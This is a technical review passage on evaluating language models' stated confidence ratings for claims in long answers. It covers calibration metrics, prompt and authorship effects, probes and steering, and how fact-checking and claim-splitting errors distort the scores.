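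None of these experiments had a reasoning model rate dozens of claims from one answer. A model can use its whole chain of thought on a single trivia question, but when it has 30 claims to rate, it may write only a line of reasoning about each.

### Many models under one prompt

Newer models' ratings differ widely even when the models receive the same request. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, and Brier scores ranged from 0.103 (best) for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.367 (worst) for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. But its Brier score equals Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimals, so this pair is weak evidence for their point.

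The range is just as wide in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), where models try to name the author of a text and state their confidence.

| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Wrong with confidence of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

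Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were underconfident, and only 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers, respectively, were confident mistakes. The models may rank differently on biographies, because recognising an author is a very different task from recalling a date of birth. Still, DeepSeek's 38-point gap shows that a recent model's confidence percentages can be far off on a hard task.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers the nearest comparison on long output, using competition mathematics. Each model rated its confidence in each claim of its own solutions, with GPT-5 as the judge. Frontier models had lower calibration error than small Qwen3 models trained to state their confidence. But the trained models' claims were correct more often when they rated them higher, while the frontier models' accuracy hardly varied with their ratings.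 Which group looks better depends on the measure, and the solutions being rated also differed in quality between models.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of raters should give every model the same list of claims, so that differences in the results come from the ratings, as in iterative tagging. The claims must also be worded identically, because Kim and Kang found that confidence in a correct answer changes with its wording. The prompt should attribute the text to the same kind of author for every model, since it can present an answer as the model's own or as the user's, as in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). But a shared list shows how well models judge claims they are given, while a user may want to know how far to trust a model's ratings of its own writing.

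A comparison must also give every model the same prompt, but one prompt isn't enough. With their original follow-up request, Meyer and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.959 for Sonnet and 0.920 for DeepSeek. With a paraphrase, DeepSeek rose to 0.944 and Sonnet fell to 0.927 or lower, which reversed their order. With so few errors, neither order is reliable. A better design tests every model with several wordings and reports the spread. If the difference between two models is smaller than the difference one model shows across wordings, the comparison hasn't shown which is better.

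Comparing models also requires using the same scale, meaning of zero, and rule for missing ratings for each one. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Many refusals came from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models that declined to reproduce words from copyrighted books, so a copyright policy affected these models' calibration scores.

Models being compared should also have the same access to search. When Kale turned search on, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Kale attributes this to overconfidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because if a model is right 90.7% of the time, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 0.093.

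The share of true claims is the easiest condition to overlook. Without search, the four models in the same study had these results:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant rating | Improvement over the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.249 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.414 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.243 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 0.755 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.185 | 19% |
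| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.731 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.197 | 19% |

The constant rating gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's own accuracy. Haiku has the worst ECE and Brier score, but it ranks second when each model is compared with its constant rating. This is because Haiku got a larger share of the questions wrong, which made its ratings harder to get right. Sonnet has the best ECE but is tied with GPT-5 at the bottom of the last column.

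If all the models rate the same list of claims, the share of true claims is the same for each model. If each model has to rate its own answers instead, a researcher can equalise the shares by dropping true claims at random. To match a model that is right half the time, the researcher would keep 100 true and 100 false claims from a model with 900 true and 100 false. This discards most of the data, and it still doesn't make the claims equally difficult, since a more accurate model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

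## Whether the rating reflects knowledge or commitment to what was written

Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912 and rates the claim at 0.9. The rating may come from what the model learned about her prizes. It may also be high only because the claim is already in the answer, in which case the model would have given a similar rating to almost any year it had written.

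To tell whether a rating reflects knowledge or commitment, researchers have changed who seems to have written the answer, swapped in a different answer, asked for the rating before the answer exists, and checked whether the rating predicts the model's later decisions better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. They have tested short answers but not the individual claims in a long one, so anything the results imply about inline tags and post-hoc ratings is a prediction.

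### The same answer from a different author

Chat models receive a conversation as messages from the user and from the assistant, which is the model's own role. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* uses this division to change who appears to have written an answer. The researchers gave six open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, MMLU questions with an answer already filled in, either in the model's own message or in the user's. They then asked for confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

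The table shows how much higher each figure was when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, MMLU | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| ECE, MMLU | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.261 |
| Confidence, MMLU without answer options | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| Confidence, GSM8K arithmetic | 0.195 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| Confidence, TruthfulQA | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
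| Confidence, MMLU, GPT-5.2 only | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.222 |

Models often flatter users by agreeing with them, which would have produced the opposite result. The gap varied widely. On MMLU, the percentages rose by 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.354 for Qwen3 30B.

The two versions of the prompt also differ slightly in their opening instructions, and one asks about "your answer" while the other asks about "the answer". Rewording alone can change ratings, but it probably doesn't explain such a large shift in the same direction in all six models.

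It can be reasonable for a model to trust its own answers more. In their normal chat format, these models got 58 to 83% of the MMLU questions right, so an option the model chose is far more likely to be correct than one picked at random. On MMLU, however, the researchers filled in all four options in turn, so most of the answers falsely presented as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen. The higher trust is harder to defend on the arithmetic questions, because the paper describes those answers as self-generated, and presenting them as the model's own still raised the ECE by 0.08 to 0.14.

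The paper recommends presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating. This lowers the ratings, but it may not help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, the percentage ratings fell by 0.181 and their ECE by 0.179, which is about what would happen if every rating dropped by the same amount. Such a drop would not change AUROC, which the paper doesn't report. Lower ratings were also bound to help on a test in which three quarters of the answers were wrong.

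An inline confidence tag is part of the model's own message, while a post-hoc request to rate a single claim usually puts the claim in the user's message and doesn't say who wrote it. Inline ratings will probably be higher than post-hoc ratings of the same claims, perhaps by 0.1 to 0.2, with little change in how the claims rank. Whether the lower ratings are better depends on how many claims are true. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of biographical claims averaged about 0.93 when 72% were true, so a drop of 0.18 would bring that average close to the share of true claims. Llama-3-8B's ratings on LongFact already matched the share of true claims, so the same drop would make them much too low.

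The closest figures for long answers are mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemma's direct tags were worse calibrated than its separate ratings on all three datasets, as predicted, but Llama's were worse on only one. The two methods also differed in how much text the model could see, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

### Answers that the researchers supplied

Kim and Kang tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The model's reply would normally contain a guess and its probability, but they filled in the guess themselves and let the model write only the probability. This let them change the answer while the model still appeared to be its author.

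| Comparison | Difference in average stated confidence |
|---|---|
| A correct answer in the dataset's standard form, over another accepted form of it | 0.114 |
| The correct answer, over another model's wrong answer to the same question | 0.056 |
| The model's own wrong answer, over another model's wrong answer | 0.044 |

Changing how a correct answer was written shifted the rating about twice as much as replacing a wrong answer with a correct one. The data on changes in wording come only from TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer. When a model had answered wrongly, it rated its own wrong answer about as highly as the correct one.

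The correct answer was rated higher than the wrong one in 32% of pairs, the same in 46%, and lower in 22%. Counting ties as half, the correct answer ranks above the wrong one with probability 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the same models rated their own answers to different questions, their average AUROC was 0.702. The comparison is rough, because another model's mistake is usually a plausible one. Still, it suggests that stated ratings rank answers largely by separating easy questions from hard ones, and much less by judging the particular answer.

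The models did notice absurd answers. When Kim and Kang supplied the answer to an unrelated question, the average rating fell to 0.183.

Kim and Kang note that they never tell the model who wrote a supplied answer. But the answer appears where the model's own guess would be, so the model may treat it as its own. That makes the test more like an inline tag than a post-hoc rating. Its results suggest that tags in a biography will mostly reflect how well known the person is or what kind of fact the sentence contains. Changing 1911 to 1912 in the sentence about Curie's chemistry prize should therefore lower the tag only slightly. Zhang and colleagues found that tags rank whole answers better than single sentences, which is consistent with this, although they didn't test it by swapping facts.

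Hiding who wrote a claim won't necessarily remove a model's preference for its own errors. Kim and Kang suggest that the extra 0.044 may come from agreement with what the model already believes, regardless of the apparent author. A model that has wrongly learned a year as 1912 will also rate "1912" highly in a list of anonymous claims. Post-hoc ratings should also shift when claim extraction replaces the model's usual name for something with a less familiar one, even if the claim stays true.

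### Before and after answering

If ratings depend mainly on the question, a model should be able to give much the same rating before it answers. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, explain why the two ratings should nevertheless differ. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the model's reasoning and $\hat{y}$ its answer. The two quantities are

$$p_{\text{before}}=\Pr(\text{correct}\mid x),\qquad p_{\text{after}}=\Pr(\text{correct}\mid x,z,\hat{y})$$

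Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets it right seven times. Before each attempt, the best rating is 0.7. Afterwards, a model that could judge its own work would rate the seven correct answers high and the three wrong ones low. If it repeats 0.7 every time, the rating doesn't distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones. *CALIBER* therefore trains the rating given before an attempt to match the share of attempts that succeed, and the rating given afterwards to match whether that particular attempt succeeded.

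In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) measured both ratings in models without such training. The figures below are for factual questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, with the rating made before the answer listed first.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.57 / 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.66 / 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.59 / 0.67 |
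| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.47 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.64 |
| Qwen3-7B | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.64 / 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.71 |

AUROC was 0.04 to 0.08 higher for ratings given after the answer than for ratings given before it. Each difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, but all seven models showed an increase. In every model, the earlier rating already had more than half of the later rating's advantage over guessing. GPT-5.4's advantage, for example, was 0.07 before answering and 0.11 afterwards.

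Answering first can affect the ratings much more when the question takes work to solve. On mathematics, Sonnet's AUROC rose from 0.50 before answering to 0.79 after, presumably because doing the calculation reveals difficulties that aren't visible in the question. On logic problems, it fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

The prompts differed in wording as well as timing. Before the model answered, Kale told it not to solve the problem, but to think briefly about how complex it was and what could go wrong. After the model answered, Kale asked only for the probability that "your answer" was correct. Encouraging doubt in the first prompt or calling the answer the model's own in the second could have affected the ratings.

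Recalling a date is closer to trivia than to mathematics, so placing an inline tag after a sentence rather than before it should improve the ranking only a little. A single rating of how well the model knows the subject, given before it writes anything, should do much to separate good biographies from bad ones. It couldn't rank claims within a biography, because they would all have the same score.

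### Commitment against correctness

A rating might also express the model's commitment to its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) uses a two-stage experiment to separate commitment from correctness. The model first answers a question and rates its confidence, without being told that another task will follow. In the second stage, it sees its answer again and either gives it to a fictitious user or replies "I don't know".

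The same ratings can then predict two outcomes, whether the answer was correct and whether the model stood by it. Kumaran calls the difference the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the gap averaged 0.16 in favour of the decision. It was about as large in four reasoning models as in four non-reasoning ones. The average gap was close to zero for token probabilities, which Kumaran calibrated on separate questions. In the non-reasoning models, token probabilities also separated right from wrong answers better than stated ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

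A positive gap alone doesn't show that ratings measure commitment. Suppose a model rates ten answers at 0.9, of which nine are right, and ten at 0.6, of which six are right, so its ratings are perfectly calibrated. If the model then stands by the first ten and withholds the others, the ratings predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70. The gap is 0.30, even though the ratings estimate how likely each answer is to be right and the model is acting on those estimates.

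Kumaran recognises this and adds a second test for the non-reasoning models. The test removes the part of each stated rating that token probabilities can account for and checks what the remainder predicts. The remainder still predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and question set (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than guessing (median 0.49). In the reverse test, after removing what stated ratings could account for, token probabilities still predicted both correctness (0.69) and decisions (0.63).

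This is good evidence that stated ratings reflect something besides an estimate of truth, but commitment may not be the only explanation. The same model makes both the rating and the later decision about an answer it can see. If it holds a false belief, it will rate an answer based on that belief highly and stand by it, so the two judgements will agree and both be wrong. Token probabilities capture only part of what a model believes, so the part of the rating they don't explain may reflect false beliefs as well as a general readiness to stand by an answer. Kumaran stresses that stated confidence still separates right from wrong answers better than chance.

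The consequences for someone editing a long answer are similar whether the model rates a claim highly because it believes it or because it is standing by what it wrote. The model has already chosen to write every sentence in a biography, so its inline confidence ratings should be mostly high and vary little. They should predict which sentences the model would remove on a second look better than they predict which are false. If the model rated claims without being told who wrote them, any tendency to stand by its own words should weaken, but false beliefs would still raise the ratings.

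A researcher could test this on long answers with little extra work. After collecting the ratings, they would ask the model whether to keep or delete each claim, then compare the ratings' AUROC for predicting deletions with their AUROC for predicting errors within each answer. If the ratings predict deletions much better than errors, removing the lowest-rated claims will leave claims that the model is more likely to keep, but the answer won't be much more accurate.

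### Evidence that confidence guides decisions

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that a model's internal confidence affects what it does, so confidence is not only a number the model has learned to write after an answer. They asked GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen 80B four-option factual questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. Token-based confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. In GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or wording.

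To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed Gemma 3's internal activity directly, using a technique called activation steering. They computed the difference between its activity on questions where it was confident and on questions where it wasn't, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions at the strongest setting towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence between the answers and the option to abstain.

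Steering Gemma from the low-confidence to the high-confidence setting raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering didn't change which options it chose, about half of the additional answers were correct, so the answers it had withheld were only a little less accurate than those it gave.

The steering experiment used confidence from token probabilities, so the evidence about stated ratings is only correlational. In all four models, stated ratings helped predict abstention even when the analysis already included token probabilities, although they separated right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did. The two kinds of confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. These results establish that stated ratings aren't arbitrary and add information about the model's behaviour,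 but not that they add information about whether its answers are true. In this respect the study is consistent with Kumaran's later work.

A last experiment by Kumaran and colleagues is relevant to prompts that tell a model to leave out doubtful claims. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. A model that was 80% confident and followed this instruction exactly would switch between answering and abstaining at a threshold of 80%. The researchers estimated that, at this level of confidence, DeepSeek switched at about 76%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%.

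GPT-4o therefore abstained half the time when it was 80% confident, even though the instructions required only 46% confidence to answer. These confidences come from token probabilities, and the model's own estimate may have been lower. In a biography, an instruction such as "omit anything you are less than 70% sure of" will probably remove different amounts of text in different models. It's safer to have the model rate every claim and let a program apply the threshold.

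### What the internal activity contains

When a model gives an inaccurate confidence rating, it may lack the knowledge to judge the claim, or it may have that knowledge but fail to express it. Researchers study this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from the numbers inside a model as it processes text.

Kale trained probes on five open models to predict whether an answer was correct. On factual questions, the probes had an AUROC about 0.10 higher than the ratings the models stated after answering, and an ECE 0.17 lower. The lower ECE isn't surprising, because each probe was trained on about a thousand labelled answers, while the model received no feedback on its ratings. Anyone with the same labels could also have recalibrated the stated ratings. The higher AUROC is stronger evidence that these models contain information about correctness that their ratings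 leave out.

The probes also did better after the answer than before it. Their AUROC on factual questions rose from 0.696 to 0.756, so the answer adds some information inside the model as well. If the same holds for long answers, better prompts or training could improve the ratings without teaching the model new facts. These results don't show whether a probe could tell wrong claims from right ones within a single biography.

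Kumaran used probes on Gemma 4 to compare commitment with correctness. Right after the model answered, and before it was told it could withdraw the answer, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would later do so. The best probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Before the model answered, the AUROC was 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the signal about the decision appeared with the answer.

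The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 partly reflects how hard the two tasks are. The model's later decision depends on its internal activity, which a probe can read, but the truth can depend on facts that the model never learned, which no probe can find. It is more telling that the probes used directions nearly at right angles to each other, which means the two signals were almost unrelated. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often it abstained. Kumaran takes this as evidence that the rating and the decision share an internal source, but does not claim that writing the rating causes the decision.

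The format of the rating may determine whether an internal signal shows up. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories about an object in one of three boxes. Some stories ruled out two boxes, which made the location certain, while others ruled out only one and left it uncertain. In the uncertain stories, the model was wrongly certain 14% of the time when it completed a sentence in words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

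The researchers then found 20 internal features that pushed the model towards words such as "might" and "could", and amplified these features in the cases the model had got wrong. This corrected 32 of 34 errors in the wording and turned 30 of 82 wrong commitments into "I don't know". It corrected one of 241 errors in the numerical scores.

Part of this contrast comes from the design. The researchers chose the features for their effect on words, so a weaker effect on numbers was likely. They also asked for a score without providing an answer to rate, and a model could reasonably write 5 because it was certain that the story didn't settle the question. The result covers one small model that didn't reason before responding. If it holds more widely, the wording of a long answer could conflict with its inline tags. For example, a model might write that Curie "may have" won the chemistry prize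 in 1912 and still tag the sentence with a 10.

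## How errors in fact-checking and claim splitting change the scores

Suppose a biography correctly states that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, the model rates the claim at 0.95, and the checker marks it as false. In the data, this looks the same as overconfidence because a high rating is paired with a label of 0. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all compare ratings with labels, so the checker's mistakes worsen the model's scores.

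### Random errors

Take 1,000 claims that a model rates at 0.95, of which 950 are true. The rating is perfectly calibrated. Now flip 5% of the labels at random. On average, 47.5 true claims become "false" and 2.5 false claims become "true", so the measured accuracy is

$$0.95\times0.95+0.05\times0.05=0.905$$

The model now seems overconfident by 4.5 percentage points, and its Brier score rises from 0.048 to 0.088. Half of the 95 claims marked false are true, so half of the model's apparent "confident errors" are mistakes by the checker.

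Random flips in the true/false labels pull measured accuracy towards 50%. If 5% of labels are flipped, claims that a calibrated model rates at 0.05 would appear to be true 9.5% of the time, so the model would look underconfident about them. But models mostly give high ratings, where flips lower measured accuracy, so they usually look overconfident.

Wrong labels also move AUROC towards 0.5. When half the claims are true and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives this factor. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* reaches an equivalent formula and gives an example in which 10% label noise lowers a perfect AUROC of 1.0 to 0.90.

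Most long answers contain more true claims than false ones, and then the damage is greater. Let $a$ be the share of claims marked true that really are true, and $b$ the share of claims marked false that really are false. If the flips have nothing to do with the ratings,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}-0.5=(a+b-1)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{real}}-0.5)$$

With 5% of labels flipped, this gives:

| Claims that are true | Claims marked true | Share of "false" labels that are wrong | Measured AUROC if really 1.00 | Measured AUROC if really 0.80 |
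|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 85% | 81.5% | 23% | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.65 |

So on a dataset where 95% of the claims are true, a rater that finds every false claim would score only 0.75. The score drops more for better raters and doesn't change for one that guesses.

### Errors that favour one method

Random errors make every method look worse without favouring any of them. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that errors related to the confidence score can change which method seems best. They compared eight confidence measures on short questions with seven ways of checking the answers, and the ranking of the measures depended on the checker. This was partly because some checkers that compare wording mark long answers wrong more often, and some confidence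 measures also give long answers lower scores. Under such checkers, answer length alone did about as well as real confidence measures, but it came last when a language model judged the answers.

For stated ratings, using the same model to rate and check claims can hide overconfidence. A model that has learned a myth as fact will rate it highly and then mark it as true. Santilli and colleagues warn against using one model for both tasks, though they expect the effect to be limited because language-model judges make relatively few errors. Giving the checker written evidence should reduce the effect further.

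Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, directly measured how labelling errors change the rank of stated confidence among other measures. They had people mark the answers of four small models to three sets of 100 short questions, then replaced the human labels with automatic ones. Under the human labels, stated confidence was the best of seven measures in three of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In those three, its average rank was 1.4 to 2.3 under automatic judges that agreed well with people, but 4.4 to 5.5 under poor judges, which included methods such as exact matching. Studies of long answers mostly check claims with a language model that is given evidence, so their labels should be closer to those of the good judges.

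Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used automatic judges, only 14 compared the judge's decisions with human ones.

### What the audits found

Even a recent, capable model can be a poor fact-checker of claims from long answers. In Meyer and colleagues' study of 100 biographical claims, Claude Sonnet 5 marked 20 as contradicted by Wikipedia. When the researchers read those 20 themselves, they moved 15 to "supported" or "insufficient evidence". Sonnet had therefore wrongly flagged 15 of the 95 claims that Wikipedia didn't contradict, or about one in six.

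The audit covered only the claims marked as contradicted, so any false claim that Sonnet had accepted as supported stayed in the data as true. Such an audit can correct errors that make a model look more overconfident than it is, but not errors that make it look less so.

The researchers audited the short answers in the same way. A program compared each answer with TriviaQA's list of accepted answers, and the researchers read every answer it marked wrong. They corrected four labels for DeepSeek Flash and three for Sonnet, and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 and Sonnet's from 0.88 to 0.919. Most of the increase came from the corrections, since dropping the question added only about 0.01. In one case, the program had marked "Hazell" wrong because the list had "James Hazell". In another, the list wrongly credited the tennis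 player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, when he won eight.

Short answers can be easy to check. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports one wrong judgement in a manual check of 100 outputs, caused by a long paraphrase. The model in that study had to mark one final answer, and the judge could reply only "Yes" or "No". Checking biographical claims is harder, because the checker must find the relevant passage in a long article and decide whether it confirms or refutes the claim. Meyer and colleagues gave Sonnet up to 30,000 characters of each article.

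*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports a 6.4% error rate for GPT-4o on 30 samples that the researchers selected and segmented by hand. This rate includes missing claims and excessive splitting as well as wrong labels, so the rate for wrong labels alone is lower. The researchers also found 95% consistency over ten runs, but this doesn't establish accuracy, because a checker can repeat the same mistake.

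An error rate of this size matters more for some of the paper's results than for others. Suppose, as a rough test, that 6.4% of all the labels were random flips:

- On LongFact, where the checker marked about 85% of Llama-3-8B's claims as true, the real share would be about 90%. Ratings that seemed to match the facts would be too low by about 0.05, which is more than the model's measured ECE of 0.035.
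- The AUROC of its ratings would rise from 0.669 to about 0.78 on LongFact, but only from 0.711 to about 0.74 on biographies. The model would then be better at ranking claims on LongFact, not worse.
- On biographies, where about half the claims are true, flips in the two directions nearly cancel out. Even if all the errors were true claims marked false, the share of true claims would rise only from 48% to 54%, while the ratings averaged about 0.74.

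The severe overconfidence on biographies is therefore real, but differences of a few hundredths in ECE on LongFact could come entirely from the labels.

Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's factuality scores by having two annotators score the same 312 sentences from 50 answers, following the same prompt. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o and the annotators' average was 0.88, compared with 0.91 between the two annotators. This is good evidence for the study's results on ranking, but much weaker evidence about calibration. If GPT-4o scored every sentence 0.1 lower than the annotators did, the correlation would be the same, but a perfectly calibrated model would seem overconfident by 0.1. The average difference between GPT-4o's scores and the annotators' would also have been useful.

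### How splitting changes the result

Claim splitting can change the scores even when the fact-checking is perfect. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) split the same biographies with several methods, which produced different numbers of claims and different shares of supported claims. Some extracted claims didn't follow from the original sentence, and these were also less likely to be supported by the knowledge source. A study that keeps them scores the model's confidence in claims it never made. The paper recommends filtering them out.

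Claims can also lose the context that made them true. If the splitter shortens "Marie Curie was the first woman to teach at the Sorbonne" to "Marie Curie was the first woman to teach", the claim becomes false. A model that rates claims with the whole answer in view may rate the original meaning at 0.95 and look overconfident. A model that sees only the shortened claim will probably rate it low and get credit for catching an error that wasn't in the biography. Bad splitting can therefore favour single-claim ratings over ratings during extraction, because the single-claim rater and the checker read the same distorted text.

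Trivial and overlapping claims can also inflate factuality scores. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times, and proposes counting only claims that are informative and distinct.

Trivial claims flatter confidence ratings too. Rater A from the first example gave 0.8 to all ten claims about Curie, eight of them true, and had an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose the splitter adds five claims such as "Marie Curie was a person" and "Marie Curie had a husband", and A rates each at 1.0. Thirteen claims are now true. In five thirteenths of the pairs the true claim has the higher rating, and the rest are ties, so

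$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\tfrac{5}{13}+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{8}{13}\approx0.69$$

The ECE is still zero and the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.11, but A is no better at finding the wrong year or the wrong place of death.

Overlap between claims can also make one error count several times. A splitter might turn the sentence about the chemistry prize into "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912", "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1912" and "Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1912". The wrong year then counts as three errors, all with similar ratings. This gives the mistake too much weight and makes the sample look larger than it is, so a confidence interval that treats claims as independent will be too narrow.

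Finally, a study must decide how to treat claims that the evidence doesn't settle. In Meyer and colleagues' audit, that choice alone changed the share of true claims by 11 points, more than twice the gap produced by flipping 5% of labels in the example above. Marking unsettled claims false penalises a model for true claims that the subject's Wikipedia page omits, and such omissions are more likely for obscure people with short pages. Dropping unsettled claims can make the model look more reliable than it is.

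### A benchmark with exact answers

SALT, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids checkers and splitters altogether. A program generates each problem along with its only correct answer, a long sequence of separate units, and compares the model's output with it unit by unit. There are six main tasks:

| Task | What the model has to write | Problems | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
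| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 148 | 1,934 |
| First-order logic | The truth value of every variable that can be deduced from some formulas | 400 | 8,410 |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix multiplied by every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 |
| DNA translation | The complementary base for each base in a sequence | 300 | 28,972 |
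| Words collection | All the words of one kind in a passage, such as colours, in order | 300 | 6,000 |

DNA accounts for more than half of the 54,797 units, but the researchers give each task equal weight when averaging. They tested more than 50 models.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* includes stated confidence. The model receives all the units of its answer in one prompt and gives each a number between 0 and 1. A second method obtains P(True) in the same way. Scores based on the answer's own token probabilities did significantly better than both methods in calibration and ranking.

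Even so, the token-based scores ranked single units poorly, as described earlier. Noisy labels can't explain this, because the answers are exact. So noisy labels may not fully explain the weak ranking of single claims in studies of biographies either.

Models that reasoned before answering got more units right and had lower ECE, but their confidence was worse at ranking right units above wrong ones. In a statistical analysis, the higher accuracy accounted for the whole improvement in ECE. It is unclear how much the ranking worsened, because the main text gives a 23.3% drop in AUROC and an appendix gives a median drop of about 5% for reasoning models. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improved ranking on short questions, but they used the models' stated confidence ratings, while SALT's main results use token probabilities.

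SALT also shows that earlier errors can make later ones more likely. On the DNA task, the researchers replaced correct bases earlier in an answer with wrong ones and had the model write the next base again. The model made more mistakes, even though the correct base depends only on the prompt. If biographies behave similarly, one wrong claim is a reason to trust the following claims less.

Even when the labels are exact, scoring can penalise a sensible rating. SALT compares units by position, so if the correct list is "red blue green" and the model writes "blue green", both of its words count as wrong. A model that is 95% sure that "blue" appears in the passage is right, but its rating looks overconfident. Matching the two lists more flexibly raised measured accuracy, especially on the logic task. The researchers kept the strict rule for their main results because a correct value in the wrong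 row of a matrix is a real mistake.

### What artificial tasks leave out

The prompt contains everything a model needs for SALT, so SALT tests confidence in working something out more than confidence in memory. A model can recalculate a matrix entry, but it has to remember the year of Curie's chemistry prize. The model also can't choose what to include in SALT. A biographer can omit a doubtful date or write "in the early 1910s", and much of the practical value of a confidence rating is that it helps the writer make that decision.

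The single correct answer probably gives token probabilities an advantage as well. Uncertainty about a digit lowers the probability of that digit. In prose, a word can have a low probability simply because the model could have phrased the sentence differently. Stated ratings don't have this problem, so their poor results on SALT may not carry over to biographies.

The researchers tested how well their results transfer by ranking the token-based measures on SALT and on two other benchmarks. At the line level, the SALT rankings agreed fairly well with those on AIME, a mathematics competition (Spearman correlations of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE). Agreement with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, was weak. The researchers left stated ratings out of this comparison. Neither of the other benchmarks asks for a long factual answer.
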